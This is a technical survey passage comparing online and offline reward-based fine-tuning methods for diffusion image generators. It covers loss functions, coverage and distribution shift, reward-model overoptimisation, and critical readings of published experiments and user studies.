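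According to Liu, He and Li, Flow-GRPO raised a model's GenEval score from 63% to 95% and its accuracy at writing words in images from 59% to 92%. Flow-GRPO trained the model on these same scores, so the gains show that the optimisation works but are weak evidence of better image quality in general.

One weakness is that every step gets the same credit, although early steps settle the layout and late ones only refine details. DenseGRPO scores the network's prediction of the finished image before and after each step, and credits the step with the change in score. This relies on scores for unfinished images, which Xu and colleagues found uninformative for much of the generation process. G²RPO instead adds randomness at a single step, chosen anew each time, and keeps the others deterministic, so differences in score are tied more closely to that step.

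### Predicting the difference in reward

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, replaced the policy gradient with a prediction task. Take two paths, a and b, for the same prompt, whose finished images score r_a and r_b. Let ℓ_θ(a) be the log-ratio between the probability of path a under the generator and under the base model, which is a sum over the recorded steps. The formula for the optimal generator also holds for whole paths, so at the optimum

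ℓ_θ(a) − ℓ_θ(b) = (r_a − r_b) / β

As in DPO, the unknown constant Z(c) has cancelled. PRDP trains the generator to make the two sides equal by minimising the squared error:

L_PRDP = E[ ( ℓ_θ(a) − ℓ_θ(b) − (r_a − r_b) / β )² ]

If image a scores 0.02 higher than image b and β is 0.01, the target is 2. Training should then raise the ratio of path a's probability to path b's to about 7.4 times its value under the base model. This loss rises again if the gap overshoots its target, unlike the DPO loss, which keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens.

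The loss still depends only on differences within a pair, so both images in a stored pair can become less likely. If the differences were right for every pair of possible paths, each path's probability would also be right, because the probabilities must add up to one. No training run can cover every pair, but fresh sampling at least includes images that have recently become more likely, so the reward model can score them.

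On its own, this loss was unstable, and the pictures soon turned into meaningless noise. Deng and colleagues therefore limit how far each update can go. They clip the log-ratio of each denoising step to within a small distance δ of its value when the batch was generated, and add up the clipped values to get ℓ_clip. The final loss is the larger of two errors:

max( ( ℓ_θ(a) − ℓ_θ(b) − (r_a − r_b)/β )², ( ℓ_clip(a) − ℓ_clip(b) − (r_a − r_b)/β )² )

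The loss is the larger of the clipped and unclipped errors. Once a step's log-ratio has moved by δ toward the target, moving it further no longer reduces the clipped error, so the loss stops falling. If an update moves the log-ratio the wrong way, the unclipped error is larger, and minimizing it moves the generator back.

The Diffusion-DPO loss can also use fresh pairs. The generator makes two images, the reward model picks the better one, and training uses that choice as if a human had made it. Liu, He and Li's DGPO extends this idea to groups. These losses add new noise to finished images, so they don't need the probability of each sampling step, and the generator can keep its fast deterministic sampler.

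Generators that make an image in a single pass have no series of denoising steps. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) introduced DrPO for these generators in *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*. DrPO typically generates 24 images per prompt, uses the reward model only to rank them, and converts each image into a vector of features. Training moves these features toward those of similar high-scoring images and away from those of similar low-scoring ones, and separately pulls them toward the base model's images.

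### Instability on large prompt sets

Deng and colleagues compared PRDP with DDPO on two sets of prompts, using Stable Diffusion v1.4 as the base model and HPSv2 as the reward. The small set contained prompts for paintings of 45 common animals. The large set contained more than 100,000 varied prompts, and each method had 1,000 rounds with 512 scored images per round. The table gives average HPSv2 scores on training prompts.

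| Training prompts | Base model | DDPO | PRDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.2855 | 0.3398 | 0.3471 |
| Over 100,000 | 0.2685 | 0.2464 | 0.3175 |

On the large set, DDPO ended with a lower score than the base model, and many of its images were irrelevant to the prompt or noise. PRDP also did well on prompts it had not trained on, scoring 0.3159 on photo prompts, compared with 0.2750 for the base model and 0.2093 for DDPO.

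Deng and colleagues suspect that DDPO's baseline caused the instability. With so many prompts, each one came up only about five times in the whole run, too few for a useful per-prompt running average, so DDPO used the average over all prompts instead. A mediocre image then gets a positive advantage only because its prompt tends to score well. The run with 45 prompts also became unstable when they removed its per-prompt average.

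The explanation is plausible, but the two methods differed in more than their loss. DDPO drew 512 prompts per round, while PRDP drew 64 and made eight images for each, so PRDP always compared images for the same prompt. Deng and colleagues report no large run of DDPO with the same grouping, so the grouping may account for much of PRDP's stability. GRPO also groups images by prompt, but it still uses a policy gradient.

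Instability is a separate problem from reward hacking, since DDPO failed to raise even the proxy reward. PRDP's HPSv2 score of 0.3175 doesn't prove that people would prefer its images, because PRDP was trained on HPSv2. Stable training can also make reward hacking more effective. When Deng and colleagues trained on the LAION aesthetic score, PRDP with a weak KL penalty ignored the prompts, as DDPO did, and scored higher than DDPO.

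### Backpropagation through the reward model

All the methods so far treat the reward model as a black box that returns a number. ReFL, which comes from the ImageReward paper, and DRaFT also use its internal workings. If the reward model is a neural network, backpropagation can compute how a small change to each part of the image would affect the score. The chain rule carries this information back to the generator's weights:

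∇_θ r(c, x_0) = (∂r / ∂x_0) · (∂x_0 / ∂θ)

This gradient indicates how to change each pixel to raise the reward, whereas a policy gradient uses only one number per image. The method needs a reward that changes smoothly with the image, so it can't use GenEval's pass-or-fail score. A tiny change to the pixels almost never alters the number of objects a detector counts, so the gradient of that score is zero nearly everywhere.

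The second factor, ∂x_0 / ∂θ, is harder to compute because the final image depends on the weights through every denoising step. Full backpropagation through all these steps uses a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable, so Fan and colleagues chose policy gradients instead. ReFL avoids most of the chain by running the generator without gradients to a random late step and scoring the network's prediction of the final image from there. DRaFT can limit backpropagation to the last few steps.

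These methods also expose the generator directly to the reward model's errors. If the score is r = q + e, where q is true quality and e is the reward model's error, then the gradient is ∂q/∂x_0 + ∂e/∂x_0, and training cannot separate the two parts. Reward models are trained to rank whole images, which doesn't ensure that their gradients are sensible. If some faint texture raises the score sharply, the gradient pushes the generator toward it, even if no image so far contains that texture. A policy gradient can exploit the same error only after the generator happens to make an image that benefits from it.

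The evidence fits this account. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION aesthetic score. ReFL and DRaFT reached high scores, but their images became much less varied and matched the prompts far less well. DDPO did not reach comparable scores, so the result doesn't show that it would do less damage at the same score. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, DDPO came to make similar images for every prompt, even though it uses no reward gradient. Black-box training seems to slow this failure but not prevent it.

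Kang and colleagues' method, SQDF, sends the reward gradient through only one denoising step. After that step, a separate network produces a clean image directly, and the reward model scores it. SQDF also uses a KL penalty, and they report that it reaches high rewards while preserving more variety.

### The cost of fresh images

Most of the computation goes into generating images. Deng and colleagues' large run generated 512 images per round for 1,000 rounds, with 50 denoising steps per image, for a total of 25.6 million steps, not counting the updates. Diffusion-DPO generates no images during training. Online training also takes more memory. Gupta and colleagues note that PPO usually keeps three models loaded: the current generator, a reference copy and the reward model.

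Some newer methods reduce the computation needed for each path. MixGRPO uses random steps only within a short window that moves along the path, and covers the rest with a fast deterministic sampler. Its fastest version cuts training time by 71%. BranchGRPO lets several images share the early part of a path before they split, and takes 55% less time than DanceGRPO.

Larger savings come from not training on the recorded path at all. Advantage weighted matching (AWM) generates finished images with any sampler, adds new noise to them, and minimises

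L_AWM = E[ A_i · ‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (x_T − x_0)‖² ]

Here x_0 is the finished image, x_T is the new noise and x_t is a mixture of the two. This is the reward-weighted loss from offline training, applied to fresh images with advantages as weights. Some of those weights are negative. Offline methods have to avoid negative weights because they may train on the same image many times. Online training soon replaces each image, which limits the damage negative weights can do but doesn't rule it out.

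A survey by Liu, He and Li reports that AWM is 24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, and that DiffusionNFT, which contrasts high-scoring and low-scoring images in a similar way, is 25 times as fast. DGPO is about 20 times faster than earlier methods. These figures come from separate papers with different set-ups, so they don't establish which method is fastest. The survey also includes a more systematic comparison, which varied the objective, the sampler and the method of estimating an image's probability. The estimation method mattered most. Estimates based on denoising error at random noise levels, which Diffusion-DPO also uses, beat step-by-step probabilities in nearly every combination.

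Newer reward models such as HPSv3 also require significant memory and computation because they build on large vision-language models. Backpropagating through HPSv3 took so much memory that Jiang and colleagues could train DRaFT on only two images at a time. DrPO, which needs only the reward model's ranking, used 3.51 times less computation for the same effective batch size. DRaFT still reached higher scores on several of the reward models they tested.

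## What does a fixed dataset leave out?

An offline method gets feedback only on the images in its dataset, so its results depend on coverage, the extent to which the dataset includes the kinds of image the best generator would make. They also depend on distribution shift, the difference between the images in the dataset and those the current generator makes. A dataset sampled from the base model has no shift when training starts, but the shift grows as training changes the generator. Such a dataset can also have poor coverage, because the best generator may mostly make images that the base model almost never makes.

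### A rare type of image

Suppose that, for one prompt, the base model makes plain images with probability 0.90, detailed ones with probability 0.0999 and a rare type with probability 0.0001. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and β is 0.25. The formula for p_opt multiplies each probability by exp(r/β), which is 1 for plain images, about 55 for detailed ones and about 163,000 for the rare type. When the results are rescaled to add up to one, the ideal generator makes the rare type 72% of the time.

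An offline method has to approximate this from a sample. A dataset of 1,000 images from the base model contains at least one of the rare type with probability 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. For a 95% chance, it would need about 30,000 images for this one prompt. If the dataset has no rare image, the weight of 163,000 is never applied, and training with the correct weights ends near 14% plain and 86% detailed.

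Whether this is a loss depends on the rare type's true quality. Let true quality be 0 for plain images and 1 for detailed ones, the same as their proxy rewards. The rare type is either excellent, with a quality of 3, or a glitch with a quality of −2 that the reward model overrates.

| Generator | Plain | Detailed | Rare | Mean quality if rare is excellent | Mean quality if rare is a glitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
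| Base model | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ideal solution, p_opt | 4% | 24% | 72% | 2.40 | −1.20 |
| Offline, no rare image in the data | 14% | 86% | 0% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Offline, one rare image in the data | 1% | 3% | 96% | 2.92 | −1.89 |

When the data contains no rare image, offline training misses most of the possible improvement in the first case and avoids a disaster in the second. It can't distinguish the two cases, so it avoids the disaster only by accident. The last row shows what happens in most of the remaining datasets. One rare image in 1,000 makes the type look ten times as common as it is, and its huge weight increases its influence further.

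Generating many images from the base model and keeping the best requires no training but runs into the same problem, since it would need about 10,000 images for each rare one. In their tutorial, Uehara and colleagues warn that reward-weighted training may struggle to produce images that score higher than its data. They add that methods that stay close to the base model are less affected by errors in the reward model, so they recommend such methods when the reward has to be learned from data.

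Online training starts from the same probability of 0.0001, so it can miss the rare type too. Fan and colleagues generated 20,000 images in their single-prompt runs, enough to include at least one rare image 86% of the time if that probability stayed constant. But training changes it. If the generator shifts to detailed images first and the rare type keeps its old ratio to plain ones, the rare type falls to about one image in 64,000. If the rare images are more extreme versions of the detailed ones, the same shift could make them more common, and the reward model would then score them as they appeared.

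The three types are also more separate here than in practice. A real generator uses the same weights for every image, so offline training on detailed images also changes how often it makes types that the dataset lacks.

### Why importance weights help only so much

The standard correction for distribution shift is importance weighting. It estimates an average over images from one generator, p, using images from another, q:

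E_p[ f(x) ] = E_q[ f(x) · p(x) / q(x) ]

Images that p makes more often than q does get more weight, and the others get less. In the example, the ideal generator has a mean proxy reward of 2.40. Estimating this from the base model's images requires a weight of 7,192 for each rare image, 2.4 for each detailed one and 0.04 for each plain one. A dataset of 1,000 images with no rare image gives an estimate of 0.24, while one with exactly one rare image gives about 22. The estimate is right only on average over many datasets. Most practical methods therefore clip the weights to a narrow range, as PPO does, which leaves much of the shift uncorrected.

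Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, applied importance weights to Diffusion-DPO. They compare each step on the path that Diffusion-DPO makes up for a stored image with what the generator would do:

w(t) = p_θ(x_t−1 | x_t, c) / q(x_t−1 | x_t, x_0)

Here q is the probability of the step on the made-up path, and p_θ is its probability under the current generator. A low weight means the generator would be unlikely to take that step. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weight fell below 0.9 only at the lowest noise levels (t between 0 and 63, out of 1,000 levels), where the picture is nearly finished. The step distributions there are very narrow, so a small error in the predicted mean can change the ratio considerably.

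Yang and colleagues then tracked the implicit rewards while training on Pick-a-Pic. With ordinary Diffusion-DPO, the rewards for both preferred and rejected images fell, as Fu and colleagues had also seen, and the gap between them stayed small. Leaving out noise levels below 60 widened the gap, but both rewards still fell. When the team used importance weights and dropped every step with a weight below 0.9, the rewards for preferred images rose and those for rejected images fell.

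They also tested a much larger shift by training the same model on 700,000 preference-labelled images from stronger generators, such as Flux and DALL·E 3. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can hardly make such images. Although the dataset contains many good images, ordinary Diffusion-DPO lowered the model's score on the HPSv2 benchmark. Importance weighting prevented the decline but brought no clear improvement. It limited the damage from images far outside the model's range but did not help the model learn to make them.

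### How much of the decline comes from stale data

A dataset that suits the generator at first may suit it less after thousands of updates. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-DPO's scores dropped noticeably after about 4,000 steps, and its images lost colour accuracy and often developed halos. The video generator CogVideoX-2B declined more abruptly, with its score on the VBench video benchmark rising from 80.91 to 81.16 after 500 steps and then falling to 67.28 by step 1,000.

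Yang and colleagues propose two corrections. The simpler one, DPO-C&M, drops the unreliable steps and multiplies the loss at the others by a clipped weight:

L_C&M = −E[ clip(w(t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · log σ( −β · T · ω_t · [ e(x⁺) − e(x⁻) ] ) ]

SIPO uses a factor to scale the gap between the two images' implicit rewards. The factor is the larger of the images' inverse weights, 1/w, after clipping. Yang and colleagues multiply the gap by this factor in the main text but divide by it in the appendix, so the intended direction of the correction is unclear.

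In either case the correction is small. The best setting tested was ε = 0.1, which keeps the factor between 0.9 and 1.1, whereas the weights in the worked example range from 0.04 to 7,192. An ε of 0.05 left the generator undertrained, and scores fell gradually as ε rose above 0.2.

The scores also suggest that most of the benefit comes from dropping or damping the unreliable steps. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO reached a PickScore of 20.97, DPO-C&M 21.57 and SIPO 21.68. DPO-C&M, the simpler correction, therefore accounts for 0.60 of SIPO's 0.71-point gain, and for about 70% of its gain on HPSv2. With SIPO, CogVideoX-2B reached 81.68 at 1,000 steps instead of collapsing.

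Another experiment by Yang and colleagues casts doubt on stale data as the full explanation. In each of ten rounds, the video generator made new pairs from 3,000 prompts, a fixed reward model ranked them, and the generator trained on them for 20 epochs. Diffusion-DPO still got worse from round to round, while SIPO stayed stable or improved slightly. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to a mixture of reward hacking and drift. But 20 epochs is long enough for the data to go stale within a round, so the experiment doesn't rule out staleness.

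### A reward model fitted to the same data

Developers can also fit a reward model to the stored comparisons once, then train the generator using the reward model's scores for newly generated images. This adds no new information about people's preferences, but it can help because the reward model can score images that aren't in the dataset.

The clearest evidence comes from language models. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared offline DPO with a version that repeatedly generates new answers and labels them with a separate preference model. Both versions started from the same data, and the preference model started from the same checkpoint as the language models, which had 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The version with new answers consistently performed better, with a larger reward model standing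 in for human judgement throughout.

Earlier work had credited such gains mainly to the fresh samples. Zhang and colleagues agree that this is part of the explanation, but they also found that the separate preference model judged new answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. They then used the preference model's predicted probabilities as labels for ordinary offline training. This performed about as well as the version with new answers and took about 42% less time. If the same holds for image generators, some of the information that offline training seems to lack is already in the dataset, but the loss doesn't extract it.

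The reward model's scores for unfamiliar images are unreliable, and training pushes the generator towards the images that score highest. Suppose 100 unfamiliar types of image all have a true quality of 0, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the highest-scoring type will typically score about 2.5, and training will favour it. In the worked example, the glitch has a proxy reward of 3 for this kind of reason. An offline method is protected from the glitch if the dataset doesn't contain it, but a reward model still gives the glitch a score, and training on that score can teach the generator to produce it.

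### Penalising uncertainty

*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents BRAID, a method for this situation, and distinguishes two ways in which a freely sampling generator can go wrong. It can leave the range of images the base model makes and produce something that is no longer a natural image. It can also stay within that range but move to images that the scored data doesn't cover, where the fitted reward may be far too high.

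BRAID has a separate penalty for each problem. Training maximises the usual KL-penalised objective with the reward replaced by r̂ − ĝ, where r̂ is the fitted reward and ĝ is an estimate of how wrong r̂ could be. The ideal generator is therefore p_opt with the same replacement.

The KL penalty discourages images that the base model rarely makes, while ĝ discourages images for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain. Neither can replace the other, because the base model can make many images that nobody has scored, and an uncertainty estimate doesn't directly measure how natural an image looks.

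Uehara and colleagues offer two ways to compute ĝ. One treats the last layer of the reward model as a list of features and penalises an image more when the training data poorly covers its combination of features. The other, the bootstrap, fits several reward models to resampled versions of the dataset and uses the lowest of their scores as r̂ − ĝ. The bootstrap works only if the models disagree about unfamiliar images, because if they all score an image too high, the lowest score is still too high.

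In the worked example, the reward model overrates the glitch by 5, so ĝ for the glitch must be at least 5 to cover the error. The penalised reward is then −2 or lower, and the generator ends near 14% plain and 86% detailed, with a mean quality of 0.86. A penalty of only 1.4 would keep the glitch below 1% of images. But ĝ depends on the amount of data, so an excellent type that is equally rare in the reward model's training data would get the same penalty. The generator would then miss it, as it does with offline training.

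### What the guarantee covers

The theory behind BRAID assumes that, with high probability, the true reward r differs from r̂ by at most ĝ for every image the base model can make. The penalised reward is then never higher than the true one. Let J(π) be the true value of a generator π, meaning its average true reward minus the KL penalty, and let Ĵ(π) be the same with r̂ − ĝ in place of r. Write p̂ for the generator that BRAID aims for. For any other generator π,

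J(π) − J(p̂) = [ J(π) − Ĵ(π) ] + [ Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(p̂) ] + [ Ĵ(p̂) − J(p̂) ]

The middle bracket is at most zero because p̂ maximises Ĵ. The last is at most zero because the penalised reward never exceeds the true one. What remains is the average of r − r̂ + ĝ over π's images, which is at most twice the average of ĝ. Converting this into an average over the scored data gives the final bound:

J(π) − J(p̂) ≤ 2 · √C_π · √( E_data[ ĝ(x)² ] ), where C_π = max over x of π(x) / p_data(x)

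C_π measures coverage. It is small if the data contains enough of the images π makes most often, and infinite if π makes an image the data never contains. Suppose the scored images in the worked example come from the base model. For the generator that makes 14% plain and 86% detailed images, C_π is 8.6, so BRAID falls short of it by at most about 6 times the typical uncertainty. For the generator that makes 72% rare images, C_π is 7,192 and the factor is 170, which makes the bound useless unless the reward model is extremely accurate.

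The guarantee improves if the reward model can generalise. Suppose the data includes bright pictures and sharp pictures but none that are both, and the true reward is a weighted sum of brightness and sharpness. A reward model that is also a weighted sum of the two can score the missing combination correctly. Uehara and colleagues replace C_π with a measure based on features, which can stay finite when C_π is infinite, so BRAID can in principle beat the best image in its data. This requires the true reward to have the same form as the reward model, which is hard to verify for human taste.

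Their experiments with DNA and RNA sequences suggest that going beyond the data is possible. They withheld the top 5% of the DNA sequences and the top 40% of the RNA sequences, and report that fine-tuned generators could still exceed the best values in the remaining data. The "true" values came from a separately trained network rather than laboratory measurements.

### BRAID on images

For images, Uehara and colleagues labelled 255,490 pictures from AVA, a photography dataset, with the LAION aesthetic predictor, which served as the true reward. They fitted a smaller network to these labels so that it would make mistakes, and trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 using that network as the reward. Since the LAION predictor ignores the prompt, they also used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to check whether each image showed the requested object. Images that failed this check scored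 0.

The comparison method had the same KL penalty as BRAID but no penalty for uncertainty. The table shows it at four checkpoints of one training run.

| Checkpoint | Mean adjusted score | Images without the requested object, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.79 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.23 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.48 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 389 |

The fitted reward rose quickly during training while the generator's images stopped matching the prompts, so the KL penalty was too weak. Uehara and colleagues report that BRAID reached higher adjusted scores than the comparison method, and that its feature-based version did so over a wide range of penalty strengths.

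The experiment is weaker evidence about gaps in the data than it first appears. Deng and colleagues' generators also came to ignore the prompts when trained on the LAION score itself, so even a perfect copy of that score could have led to the same collapse. The penalty may have helped simply because the collapsed pictures look unlike AVA photographs. The comparison run was still in good condition at its second checkpoint, so anyone able to measure true quality could have stopped there. Uehara and colleagues used a limited number of true scores to choose stopping points and penalty strengths, which a developer with only a fixed dataset could not do.

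### When one comparison is worse than none

In the worked example, a rare image changed the result more when it was included than when it was left out. Preference data has a similar weakness, because people sometimes pick the worse option. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an option that is worse by one point still wins 27% of the time. Over many comparisons of the same pair, this does no harm, because the opposite results balance each other and the DPO loss is lowest at a gap of exactly one point. But if the pair is compared only once and the worse option wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens in that option's favour.

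*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) analyses this problem for language models. It separates two kinds of distribution shift that discussions of offline training often merge. One is between the data and the final model, and the other is between the data and the initial model. The second matters because many developers use preference data that came from other models.

Rashidinejad and Tian describe two types of reward hacking that can arise when a dataset barely covers an option. In Type I, a bad option may win by luck, and training then makes it much more likely. In Type II, a good option loses by luck, and training makes the model avoid something it already did well.

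They prove that both can happen in small problems with three options and true rewards between 0 and 1. In one case, the data covers the best option well and includes a single comparison with a bad one. DPO and several of its variants then end more than 0.15 below the best achievable reward, with a probability of at least about 10%. In the other case, the initial model is already the best one possible, and training lowers its average reward by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least about 10%. For DPO, both results hold for every value of β. The KL penalty measures distance from the initial model, not how often the data covers an option, so strengthening it doesn't solve the problem.

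Rashidinejad and Tian use a different remedy for each risk. Their method POWER guards against bad options that look good by luck by choosing the model that does best under the least favourable reward that still fits the data. It has a guarantee similar to BRAID's, that its model does nearly as well as the best one the data covers. But POWER fails in the case where the initial model was already best, losing more than 0.2. They therefore add labels that change during training. When a pair is rarely compared in the data, its labels move toward the preference implied by the current model until the updates fade, which keeps the model close to where it started. The model still follows the data on pairs that are compared often.

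They tested the combination on language models with 8 billion parameters, using AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction following, to measure the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length. With about 7,000 pairs from an existing dataset, the win rate was 31.5%, compared with 18.5% for DPO. When the initial model generated the answers itself, which removes the initial shift, the improvement was smaller, from 40.9% to 47.2%, as the theory would predict. However, the two set-ups also had different initial models. In a second pair of tests, with prompts from a dataset of about 61,000 pairs, the improvement was just under 5 points in both set-ups, so a larger initial shift didn't bring a larger benefit.

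## Which approach gives better images?

Online training usually reaches a higher proxy reward than offline training, but the evidence that its images look better is mixed. Human raters judged images in two comparisons. Raters in the 2023 comparison preferred images from an online method, DPOK, but raters in the 2026 comparison preferred images from an offline method, GDRO, to those from the online method Flow-GRPO.

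Most comparisons of the two approaches are hard to interpret because they changed several things at once, any of which can affect the final images. Online images are generated more recently than stored ones, but they may also differ in quality. Online training may also move the generator further from the base model in the same number of updates.

### The 2023 test on four prompts

To compare DPOK with reward-weighted training, Fan and colleagues trained a separate model on each of four prompts, which tested colour ("A green colored rabbit"), composition ("A cat and a dog"), counting ("Four wolves in the park") and location ("A dog on the moon"). Every run used ImageReward as the reward and included a KL penalty. For the offline runs, they chose KL-O because it gave better-looking images than KL-D.

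Both methods raised the ImageReward score, and the online models scored higher than the offline ones. Fan and colleagues also rated 50 images from each model with the LAION aesthetic predictor, which neither method had trained on. The offline models scored lower than the online ones on this predictor, and sometimes lower than the base model. The offline models' images often had over-saturated colours.

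Eight raters then compared the two methods, using 40 images per prompt from each. They saw two sets of four images, made from the same random seeds, without knowing which model made which. They chose the set that matched the prompt better and, separately, the set with better image quality. They consistently preferred the online models' images on both criteria.

This evidence is stronger than a comparison of proxy rewards because it relies on human judgement, but it covers only four prompts, with a separate model for each. A practical generator has to handle every prompt with the same weights. Fan and colleagues also trained DPOK on larger sets, with 104 captions from MS-COCO (a collection of captioned photographs) and 183 prompts from DrawBench (a set of test prompts). The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on the MS-COCO captions and from 0.13 to 0.58 on the DrawBench prompts,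 and the aesthetic scores rose slightly. There were no offline runs to compare them with.

The two methods also had different losses. DPOK uses a policy gradient, while the offline runs used a weighted denoising error, which doesn't lead to p_opt even with unlimited data. On the rabbit prompt, the KL penalty let online training reach both a high ImageReward score and a high aesthetic score. In offline training, it improved the aesthetic score but generally lowered ImageReward. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because the online penalty applies to new images at every update, while the offline penalty applies only to the stored ones. So DPOK beat one particular offline method, and the experiment can't show how much of its lead came from using new images.

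### An offline method that raters preferred

Wang and colleagues found the opposite with GDRO, which learns from stored groups of scored images. The base model scored 0.58 on the OCR task. The researchers compared GDRO and Flow-GRPO when both scored 0.87, and included a later Flow-GRPO checkpoint that scored 0.95.

Twenty-one people looked at 20 groups of four images, one from each model. For each group, they picked the best image for text accuracy, match with the prompt and general quality, or declared a tie among the three trained models. The table shows each model's share of the 420 votes per question.

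| Model (OCR score) | Text accuracy | Match with prompt | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (0.58) | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO (0.87) | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.87) | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.95) | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie among trained models | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

GDRO won almost twice as many quality votes as Flow-GRPO at the same score. The two Flow-GRPO models may have taken votes from each other, but that can't explain the whole gap, because together they won 26.0% of the quality votes, fewer than GDRO alone.

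GDRO did not clearly beat the base model on quality, since its lead of 0.7 percentage points amounts to three votes. It made the words more accurate with little visible loss of quality, which is useful but not a general improvement in how the pictures look. The many ties on text accuracy suggest that raters barely noticed the difference between OCR scores of 0.87 and 0.95. Flow-GRPO gained part of its score by making words larger and straighter, which helps the text-recognition program read them but leaves less room for the rest of the picture.

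The user study's 420 votes come from only 20 groups of images, so a few unusual prompts could have a large effect on the result. Wang and colleagues also trained on GenEval but ran no user study for that task.

### Was the offline data responsible?

The same experiments show that using stored images doesn't protect a generator by itself. Wang and colleagues also trained with offline DPO in the same framework, and it was unstable on both tasks. On OCR it reached about 0.82 before collapsing, with some words turning into watermarks. On GenEval it rose only from 0.62 to 0.65 before images began to break down. Since both methods are offline, GDRO's advantage over DPO must have another source, most likely its larger groups and the extra term that protects the best image. The comparison doesn't include an online version of GDRO, which would have helped show what the stored data contributed.

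The KL penalty could also explain GDRO's lead over Flow-GRPO. According to *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), the standard Flow-GRPO objective includes one. Wang and colleagues don't state whether their Flow-GRPO runs had one, or how strong it was.

The GDRO paper's own tests show how much the strength of the penalty, β, can matter. With β = 12, OCR training was stable. With β = 6, the model reached an OCR score of 0.85 after about 100 steps, but its images had stripes and had lost much of their quality. On GenEval, β = 6 worked better than 12, while β = 4 led to collapse. Wang and colleagues suggest that correcting the number and position of objects requires changing the picture more than correcting letters does, so it needs a looser penalty.

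GDRO therefore used a penalty strength chosen for each task. If the Flow-GRPO runs had a weak penalty or none, they may have lost quality for the same reason that GDRO did with β = 6. The user study is good evidence that this version of GDRO beat this version of Flow-GRPO, but weak evidence about how offline and online training compare in general.

The tasks may also have suited offline training. Many of the base model's images already contained correct or nearly correct words, so the stored groups included good examples to learn from. A group of 16 images has an 81% chance of containing at least one success if the prompt succeeds 10% of the time, but only a 15% chance if it succeeds 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GDRO lacks online exploration, and that this may limit it on rewards that require a more active search.

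Fan and colleagues describe a prompt where exploration might matter. When asked for "Four roses", Stable Diffusion tended to draw pictures related to a whiskey of that name. Online training with ImageReward taught it to draw the flowers and raised the average score from −0.52 to 1.12. A dataset drawn from the base model would probably contain few good pictures of the flowers. But Fan and colleagues didn't train an offline model on this prompt, so we don't know whether it would have failed.

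### A score corrected for lost quality

User studies are too slow to run at every checkpoint, so Wang and colleagues designed a score that falls when quality does. They used UnifiedReward, a model that rates images from 1 to 5 for match with the prompt, coherence and style. For the OCR task, the formula is

corrected score = r · (u − 3) + 0.2

where r is the OCR score and u is the average of the three ratings. Most averages lie between 3 and 4, so subtracting 3 makes small differences count for more. The 0.2 only makes the results easier to plot.

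On GenEval, u leaves out the rating for how well an image matches the prompt. GenEval prompts name objects and their attributes but give no further details, so this rating kept rising even as the images lost detail and came to look like flat drawings.

| Task and model | Training score | Corrected score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR, base model | 0.584 | 0.449 | – |
| OCR, GDRO | 0.872 | 0.570 | 29.6 |
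| OCR, Flow-GRPO | 0.871 | 0.548 | 59.7 |
| OCR, Flow-GRPO trained for longer | 0.954 | 0.481 | 149.1 |
| GenEval, base model | 0.618 | 0.465 | – |
| GenEval, GDRO | 0.852 | 0.515 | 68.4 |
| GenEval, Flow-GRPO | 0.852 | 0.476 | 250.3 |
| GenEval, Flow-GRPO trained for longer | 0.893 | 0.464 | 340.0 |

At equal training scores, GDRO has the higher corrected score on both tasks. Its OCR margin may be slightly smaller than the table shows, because applying the formula to GDRO's published ratings gives 0.565 rather than 0.570. The formula reproduces the other OCR values in the table.

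The correction depends heavily on subtracting 3. Multiplying r by u directly would rank the longer Flow-GRPO run first on OCR, with 3.14 to GDRO's 2.98, even though that run won only 8.1% of the human quality votes. The user study therefore supports subtracting something, but 20 groups of images are too few to determine how much.

UnifiedReward's scores also differed from human judgments of how well the images matched the prompt. At an OCR score of 0.87, it rated Flow-GRPO slightly above GDRO (3.29 to 3.28), while the raters preferred GDRO by about two to one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected score shows the trend of reward hacking but can't measure it precisely.

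The corrected score may be most useful for deciding when to stop training. Flow-GRPO's GenEval score kept rising throughout training, but its corrected score began to fall after about 100 GPU-hours. The Flow-GRPO checkpoint in the table that matches GDRO's training score comes well after that peak. GDRO's corrected score didn't rise throughout training either, but its best was higher than Flow-GRPO's.

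### What the GPU-hours may leave out

GDRO reached the same training score as Flow-GRPO in half the GPU-hours on OCR and 27% of them on GenEval. But Wang and colleagues don't state whether these hours include generating the stored images.

If the GPU-hours leave out generating the dataset images, the saving may disappear. GDRO saved 30.1 GPU-hours on the OCR dataset, which had about 314,000 images, so it would save GPU time overall only if each image took less than about 0.35 seconds of GPU time to generate. GenEval had 50,000 prompts with 16 images each, or 800,000 images, and the limit there is about 0.82 seconds per image.

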